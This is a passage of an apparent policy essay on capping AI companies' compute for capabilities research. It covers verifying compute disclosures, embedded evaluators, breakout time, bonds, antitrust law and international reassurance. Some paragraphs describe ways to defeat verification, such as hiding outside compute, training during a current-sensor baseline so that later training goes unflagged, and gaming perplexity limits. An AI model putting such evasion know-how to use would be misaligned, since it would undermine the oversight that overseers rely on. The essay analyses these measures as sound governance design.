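Finally, the auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is divided as the company reported, and that the company has no other compute. Inspectors faced the same two problems with South Africa's uranium records. The second task involves all the difficulties of counting chips, including rented ones.

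### A million chips under a 15% cap

If a company had the equivalent of one million H100s and divided them as in Dean and Larsen's example, it would use 640,000 for capabilities R&D. A 15% cap would allow 150,000, so the company would have to move 490,000 to other work. The right-hand column shows one way it might do so.

| Use | Before | Under a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 210,000 | 540,000 |
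| Programs that detect misuse | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Capabilities R&D | 640,000 | 150,000 |
| Other research, including safety | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The 210,000 chips serving customers include 20,000 whose output is later used for training. Dean and Larsen count these as capabilities compute too, which brings their starting figure to 66%. The right-hand column assumes the company stops training on that output.

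The company keeps all its chips and can earn money from most of the ones it moves, so the cap would cost it much less than leaving them idle, as long as there are customers. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (extremely fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put stronger rules in place.

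Dean and Larsen do not think their basic audit could withstand determined cheating. A company might use outside compute that never enters its logs, or mislabel capabilities work. They argue that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. In their short summary of this estimate, they do not specify what the 6% is a share of, which greatly affects how large the error could be.

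The main figures in the disclosure are shares of the company's total compute. If the 6% error is also a share of the total, it amounts to 60,000 chips, or 40% of the permitted 150,000. A company reporting 15% might then be using 21%, and a rival could be sure the company was within the cap only if the reported figure was 9% or less. If the 6% is a share of the permitted amount, the error is 9,000 chips and hardly matters. A cautious rival should plan for the larger error until an audit shows otherwise.

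Even with an audit error of 60,000 chips, the cap would cut a company's compute for capabilities research by two-thirds, from 640,000 chips to 210,000. The error matters more for the balance between competitors, because a company that exploited it fully would have 40% more research compute than an honest one of the same size. The same 60,000 chips would have been less than a tenth of the company's capabilities compute before the cap, so a tighter cap requires a more accurate audit.

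### Checks that rely less on the company's records

An AI company's logs contain some of its most valuable secrets, and a rival or foreign government may distrust both the logs and the auditor who checks them. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that show whether a company is keeping to its limit but reveal little else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about advanced AI could help countries avoid an arms race.

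Outsiders might be able to check a limit on AI computing power by measuring the electric current flowing into a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of this current while the chip was idle, training an AI model or running one, using a coil that measures current without interrupting the circuit. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, which were idling and answering questions, so the monitor treated any other pattern as suspicious and needed no examples of cheating.

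The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In another test, the chip alternated between declared work and hidden training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

That false alarm rate would be unmanageable in a large data centre. If each of a million chips set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 114,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms. The initial recording of honest work is another weak point. Leaving out idle time is an easy mistake to notice, because the monitor then gives an alarm almost continuously when the chip is idle. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any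 sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

Current readings also provide narrower information than Dean and Larsen's audit. They distinguish training a model from running one, but capabilities research includes a lot of running models, and some training is for safety. A sensor could therefore help confirm that a cluster had stopped training altogether, but not that a company was using 15% of its compute for capabilities research.

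*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, describes devices that tap the network cables of an AI company's servers. The devices pass a record of the traffic to a sealed computing facility, where machines repeat some of the work and compare the results with the record. If they repeated one job in a thousand, chosen at random, a company that falsified 3,000 jobs would have a 95% chance of being caught. The facility would release only a report in a format that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

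Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, because repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring would expose tampering. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually replace the repeated calculations. The overview also argues that a model's total training compute and the split between training and running models are too coarse to rely on alone where secret cheating could bring a strategic advantage.

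Other engineers have proposed secure hardware that would accompany each AI chip and certify how the chip was being used, without disclosing the work itself. Inspectors could update what it checks as the rules changed. But chips already in data centres don't have it, so a limit that depended on it would take years to cover most of the world's compute.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 | What it exposes |
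|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has a tool but no start date for requiring location checks | Which region a data centre is in |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is doing only the declared kind of work | Tested experimentally | When and how heavily chips work, and possibly some detail of the computation |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Which jobs the servers ran | A design | Only the agreed report, if the sealed facility stays secure |
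| Secure hardware with each chip | Whether the chip's use follows the rules | A design that needs new hardware | Only the agreed report, if nobody breaks into the hardware |

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey from 1 December, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. David says he is not an expert, but nothing in the published work contradicts his conclusion. He expects that a treaty to pause training now would mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. He thinks better tools would matter mainly because they would let the data centres turn back on. A company that wants rivals to believe in a 15% cap in 2027 will have to rely mostly on people reading its records.

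### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let such people in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

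OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These rights would need adjusting for a compute audit. A company's chip count is commercially sensitive and so an obvious thing to redact, but without it, a rival that read "15%" wouldn't know whether that meant 50,000 chips or 500,000. Any delay in publication adds directly to the time cheating can go unseen, which affects whether restraint is worthwhile. A fortnightly disclosure published three months late would be about as useful as a quarterly one.

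Neither company's evaluators are likely to be auditing compute at present. On 10 November, almost four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Lifland was still proposing audited disclosures as a first step. A week later, Dean and Larsen wrote as if companies had yet to build the logs. Access like an employee's would probably let METR's staff ask for such records, but checking them would be closer to accountancy than to studying how a model behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors cover four categories of risk, a much larger task than confirming how a company divides its chips.

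*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models. It describes work on confidential auditing, in which a company would not have to hand its model over to the auditor. Evaluators may also rely on AI companies for funding. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face with $400,000 worth of AI usage credits that OpenAI paid for. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors need a licence. California has passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

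In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to promises such as OpenAI's to resume training once it is confident in its safeguards. It is a weaker objection to a cap on compute, because people can count a job's chip-hours without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is, even if they disagree about whether the job is capabilities research.

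### Whether better algorithms undo the limit

Even if auditors could measure compute perfectly, critics would still object that a fixed limit gets looser every year, because better algorithms and data achieve the same result with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly by a factor of ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The table shows how much compute would be needed today to match a future training run exactly at the limit.

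| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times the limit | 9 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 16 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 60 times | 60 times | 3,600 times |

At any of these rates, a fixed limit would soon stop restraining much. Regulators would have to cut it by two-thirds a year just to keep up with the slowest.

But the highest figures probably exaggerate the problem. MIRI's estimate tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing power, including levels that other models had reached long before. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, since a later developer can learn from what has already worked. Epoch AI also warns that existing estimates depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change a result by nearly a factor of ten.

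Progress might also slow if training runs stopped growing. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, found that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run, and that these account for most of the gains in pretraining efficiency over the past decade. Most of the innovations tested helped equally at every scale, but together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may therefore result from using more compute, and some of those gains would not appear under a fixed limit.

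The objection is strongest against a limit on single training runs, because such a limit lets companies keep looking for better algorithms. They accumulate improvements that they aren't allowed to use in a large run, and when the limit rises they can use all of them at once. Lifland calls this a software overhang. Thieves could also steal the improvements and give them to a developer that observes no limit.

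A cap on capabilities R&D avoids part of this problem, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. With 150,000 chips instead of 640,000, they would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements. They would still find some, and each would let them do more with the permitted chips.

A company under a percentage cap can still add research chips by buying more chips overall. The company in the example would be back to 640,000 research chips once it owned about 4.3 million chips, while still reporting 15%. That would take about two years if it doubled its chips every year, or about 16 months if it tripled them every year. A percentage cap therefore also needs a ceiling on the total number of chips, or a percentage that falls as the total grows.

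Measuring the models themselves would capture gains from both chips and algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, the text-prediction score that Altman and Brockman also suggested, to compare developers and set common limits. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, although it wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year of the previous four years, although the newer rate is based on less than a year of models. A limit based on the earlier trend would have been badly out of date within months.

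These scores combine gains from more compute and better algorithms, so they cannot show how much each contributed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to compute alone as a measure because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

Perplexity has problems too. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which other companies cannot use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could easily prepare a shared test, but note that companies could game the score. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one. A limit on perplexity would also leave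 later stages of training unrestricted, which might be enough to turn existing models into superhuman researchers. The three authors still support such a limit, preferably alongside others.

Another way to slow the search for better algorithms is to make researchers wait before using the newest model, as Anthropic has promised to do for 14 days. Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) consider compute caps about as good as such waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect in the long run. Checking even a 14-day wait would require the same records as a cap. An auditor would need a log of which model was running on every internal chip, and evidence that no chips were missing from it.

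## What would make an AI company's limit hard to reverse

An audit can show that a company is currently within its limit. Its rivals also want to know how soon it could exceed the limit and what it would lose by doing so.

### Breakout time for compute

For a limit on compute, breakout time is how long a company needs to regain the computing power it gave up. Suppose two companies each use the equivalent of 150,000 H100 chips for capabilities research and would each use 640,000 without a limit. The first owns a million chips and uses most of the rest to serve customers. The second never ordered the additional chips it would have used for research. An auditor counting research chips would report the same figure for both, even though the first could break out sooner by reassigning chips it already owns.

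The first company could return 490,000 chips to research within days, because its engineers would only have to stop some programs and start others. The second would have to buy the chips, find a building and secure more than 600 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling.

Anthropic signed a contract with Google and Broadcom in spring 2026 for chips that start arriving in 2027. A large data centre usually takes a year or two to build, and connecting it to the grid can take longer. In 2024 the utility serving Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years. Companies can generate their own electricity, but by the end of 2025 the turbine maker GE Vernova had sold almost all the turbines it could produce before 2029. Faster construction is still possible, as xAI showed in 2024 when it got 100,000 chips running in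 Memphis in about four months by using an empty factory and mobile generators.

A company could reverse its limit quickly by renting computing power. Anthropic ran short in March 2026 and had rented a SpaceX data centre by May. But renting 490,000 chips at $5 an hour each would cost about $21 billion a year, and few owners have that many to spare. The 50,000 older chips that Anthropic gave up would meet only about a tenth of that need. A company could still sign an option to rent chips later, so auditors would need to see its contracts as well as its machines.

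A short breakout time is less dangerous if rivals can respond just as quickly. The table shows how long a company that broke a shared limit would have more research compute than its rival. It assumes audits every two weeks, one week to move chips back to research, two years for construction, and at most six months for a rival to notice a building site.

| | Rival has spare chips | Rival has to build |
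|---|---|---|
| Cheat has spare chips | Up to 3 weeks | About 2 years |
| Cheat has to build | No time, because the rival can respond first | Up to 6 months |

A company that never buys the extra chips makes its promise more believable, but it is very vulnerable if its rival keeps a large reserve of chips. The naval powers avoided this problem in 1922 by scrapping ships at the same time.

### Bonds and hostages

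A company could also hand over something valuable, such as a bond, that it would forfeit by breaking its promise. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson compared such pledges to hostages. In his main example, a supplier has to build specialised equipment for one buyer and will lose money if the buyer cancels. The buyer can reassure the supplier by offering a hostage that the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. Williamson warned that a supplier that values the hostage may provoke a breach to keep it. An AI company's forfeited bond should therefore go to a charity rather than a rival, and an independent arbitrator should decide whether the company has broken its promise.

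The race model set out earlier can be used to estimate how large a bond would have to be. Suppose the quarterly discount factor is 0.9, racing alone earns 10 a quarter, and joint restraint earns 3. Restraint then fails if cheating goes unseen for a year, but a bond of about 17, or five and a half quarters of profit under joint restraint, would be enough to restore it. If racing alone earns 20, the bond has to be about 69, or 23 quarters of that profit.

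In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss similar deposits for governments and identify three difficulties that also apply to companies. If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, its owner can keep the promise until then and break it the next day. A sum that seems enormous now may be trivial to an owner that powerful AI has made much richer. And a sufficiently powerful owner might simply take the deposit back.

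To address the first difficulty, they suggest that the owner deposit chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host can seize or destroy the chips after a breach. It never has to return them, because the owner can use them throughout. An AI company could similarly rent chips from an independent host that agreed to cut off access if an auditor reported a breach. The host would lose a paying customer by doing so, so it would need a reason to honor the agreement.

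American courts might also refuse to enforce a bond large enough to deter racing, because they generally reject contract clauses that punish a breach with a payment far above the harm it causes. The company and the holder could also agree to cancel the bond, as the parties could in Schelling's house sale.

### Contracts, charters and trustees

Lenders often restrict what a borrower may spend and can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the terms. A loan to an AI company could include a ceiling on chips. But lenders mainly want their money back, so they would probably waive the ceiling if more chips made the company more profitable. Anthropic's existing contracts give it a reason to use more computing power, because it must pay for much of that power even if it doesn't use it.

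Customers have a stronger interest in enforcement. If a company has promised them the output of 490,000 chips for two years, it can't move those chips to research without paying refunds and damages. Few customers have made such long commitments. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had firmly committed to $10.8 billion of future purchases. Even if Anthropic made no profit, that would pay for about 250,000 chips for one year at $5 an hour.

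A company could write the limit into its charter. Under Delaware law, changing a charter normally requires both a board decision and a shareholder vote. At a listed company, the vote would usually give rivals a few weeks' warning. The requirement would offer little protection if shareholders themselves wanted to remove the limit, as OpenAI's investors wanted to remove the profit cap. Rivals and the public generally could not sue to enforce the charter.

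Outside trustees with a veto would be a stronger safeguard, because they can be people with no money at stake. Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to its safety policy, but the trust cannot veto them. The strength of a veto would also depend on who could change the trust, and Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

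### Penalties for false statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

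If a developer put a compute limit in its framework and then lied about keeping it, the state's attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The developer could also drop the limit legally by publishing a new framework and explaining the change within 30 days.

Federal securities law carries larger penalties. Investors can sue over a material falsehood that cost them money, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue too. A company could be liable for saying "We use 15% of our compute for capabilities research" if it knew that was false. But if a listed company makes a forecast, such as "We will stay below 15% next year," it can usually protect itself by warning investors that its plans may change.

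Investors may also have no losses to sue over. If a company secretly exceeded its limit and its shares rose when this came out, shareholders would have lost little from the lie. The regulator could still act, but it exists to protect investors, not competitors. These laws are therefore more useful for keeping audits honest than for making a limit last.

### Voluntary promises with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. Skipping safety precautions saves money and makes a developer faster, but a disaster may wipe out its gains. Developers can choose whether to accept a penalty for breaking a safety commitment.

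Suppose two developers are competing and skipping precautions makes either one 50% faster. If the probability of disaster is below about 33%, both earn more by skipping them. Above about 78%, both take precautions without enforcement. In between, both would be better off being careful, but competition leads them to skip precautions.

Before the race, the developers can agree to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty. But in the main version of the model, developers willing to sign also take risks when their opponent refuses, so refusing gives the opponent no head start.

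Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing well. When risk was moderate, voluntary agreements with sanctions often produced more careful development than sanctions alone. When risk was low, players mostly refused to sign and raced, which was the better outcome in the model, whereas penalties for everyone could suppress racing. Weak sanctions worked less well. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some players signed and then cheated.

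The low-risk result does not apply to a disaster that harms everyone, because in the model only the developer that took the risk loses its gains. The model also assumes that someone can detect a developer that cheats and slow it down. One AI company has no direct way to slow another, although a government or a chip supplier might.

### Commitments that start when rivals match them

A company worried about falling behind could promise a limit that takes effect only once its rivals accept the same one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. This was an expectation, not a promise. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but its policy on competitors leaves such judgments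 largely to the company.

A more precise version might name the companies, the limit and the auditor. Each company could sign separately, and the limit would take effect 30 days after the last one signed, so no company would have to restrain itself first. Because signing would not restrict a company until all had signed, an early signature would be weak evidence of its intentions, but a refusal would be visible.

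Companies could also cut in steps, like Schelling's two parties who exchange small instalments. Suppose each company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and wants to reach 15%. Each could cut its share by about ten percentage points at a time, making the next cut only after an audit had confirmed everyone's last one, so no company would have cut more than one step further than the others. This would take five rounds, or about ten weeks with fortnightly audits.

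Only the rivals would enforce such an arrangement, by resuming their own research if someone cheated. It could also collapse if one company wrongly doubted another's audit.

### Why a joint limit may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they hold some agreements illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a joint pause in developing and releasing models could count as such an agreement.

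The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange their restraint. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact to pause carries the most risk. An intermediate design has each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The notification duties, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

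Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. A society of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In an earlier case involving research, the US government accused American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial.

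A cap on research compute might be easier to defend than a full pause because the chips taken off research could immediately serve more customers, though those customers would wait longer for better models. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes the potential harm to paying subscribers.

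*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers' antitrust complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers would have to show an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Scott Sheffield's public calls for restraint among oil producers led to a similar accusation.

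### The exemption that companies want

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit safety talks between competitors, not take part in them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request, in which AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk about safety would not necessarily cover an agreement to cap compute.

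Many people suspect AI companies of "moat-digging", which means keeping out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for exemptions a ruse. A limit on chips could indeed protect the companies that already have the most, especially if it froze everyone's current share.

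Antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another said agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, because they have no expertise in safety and might start weighing other social goals too.

Several people have suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would give companies some comfort, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests.

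An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour since then for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, but that such a law is unlikely soon. Companies would not be conspiring if they stopped because the law required it. The law would also bind American companies that did not want to join, and no company's board could repeal it.

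### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not such a law. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
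- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

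None of the reported terms limits compute or requires companies to disclose how they use it. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, did not promise to report or restrict its sales. The outside auditors could check compute if the companies asked them to, and the companies could discuss a limit at the regular meetings. But a president's encouragement does not make an agreement on a limit legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that government officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse a scheme by oil companies to prop up prices.

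### Rivals that do not join

No Chinese developer signed the accord, and an American law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. DeepSeek's founder has shown no interest in slowing down. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's June proposal as a conditional pause, in which leading companies in several countries would have to stop together under effective verification.

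American companies could still slow down for a while if they were ahead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". If they were six months ahead and slowed to half speed while their rivals continued at full speed, the lead would last a year. At three-quarters speed, it would last two. These figures are optimistic, because followers can often learn from what the leader has done.

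A limit could include a clause releasing companies from it if an outsider came within, say, three months of the leaders. The clause would reassure companies that they would not lose the race by signing, but it would also let outsiders determine how long the restraint lasted. American controls on chip exports lengthen that time by slowing outsiders abroad.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than international regulation, and worries that an international scheme could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

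But Carlsmith also argues that countries may be in the kind of race described earlier, in which each would rather stop if the other did. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligence alone, and 10% if nobody does. A country that rushes when its rival has stopped adds 40 percentage points to a risk that it also faces, but its leaders will stop only if they believe these estimates.

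### Reassurance between states

Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider what happens if no such agreement holds and the United States gains an overwhelming lead. A rival that expected to be at the mercy of the United States might attack first. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would convincingly commit not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival, which would not require it to give up any computing power.

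In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack before the American lead becomes decisive. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units from a war, and an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rival.

An aggressive government that would gain 100 from dominating its rival could give up 20 on a gesture of goodwill, avoid a war and still come out 80 ahead. A restrained government would make the same gesture, so the rival can't tell from it which kind of government it faces. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint can work, but only if it is at least 100. If the penalty were 20, the aggressive government would accept it and dominate its rival anyway.

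Patell and Guest give two reasons why even a large penalty might fail. AI could make the United States so powerful that it no longer feared the penalty. Its leaders or their aims could also change, so a rival might learn little from a sincere promise today about the government that would later have to keep it.

They therefore recommend combining several measures. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, reduce the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and give Congress more say over a first strike. More speculative ideas include weapons that work only after an enemy attacks and an automatic penalty modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, a complaint of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

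Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. They think real governments will be less certain, so partial reassurance might prevent a war. Reassurance might also be needed only until the rival caught up.

Their most concrete way to penalize a broken promise is to keep American chips abroad, where a host could seize them, but this conflicts with American export controls. A neutral host might reduce that conflict, but it would have to be willing to cut off the United States and able to withstand the consequences.
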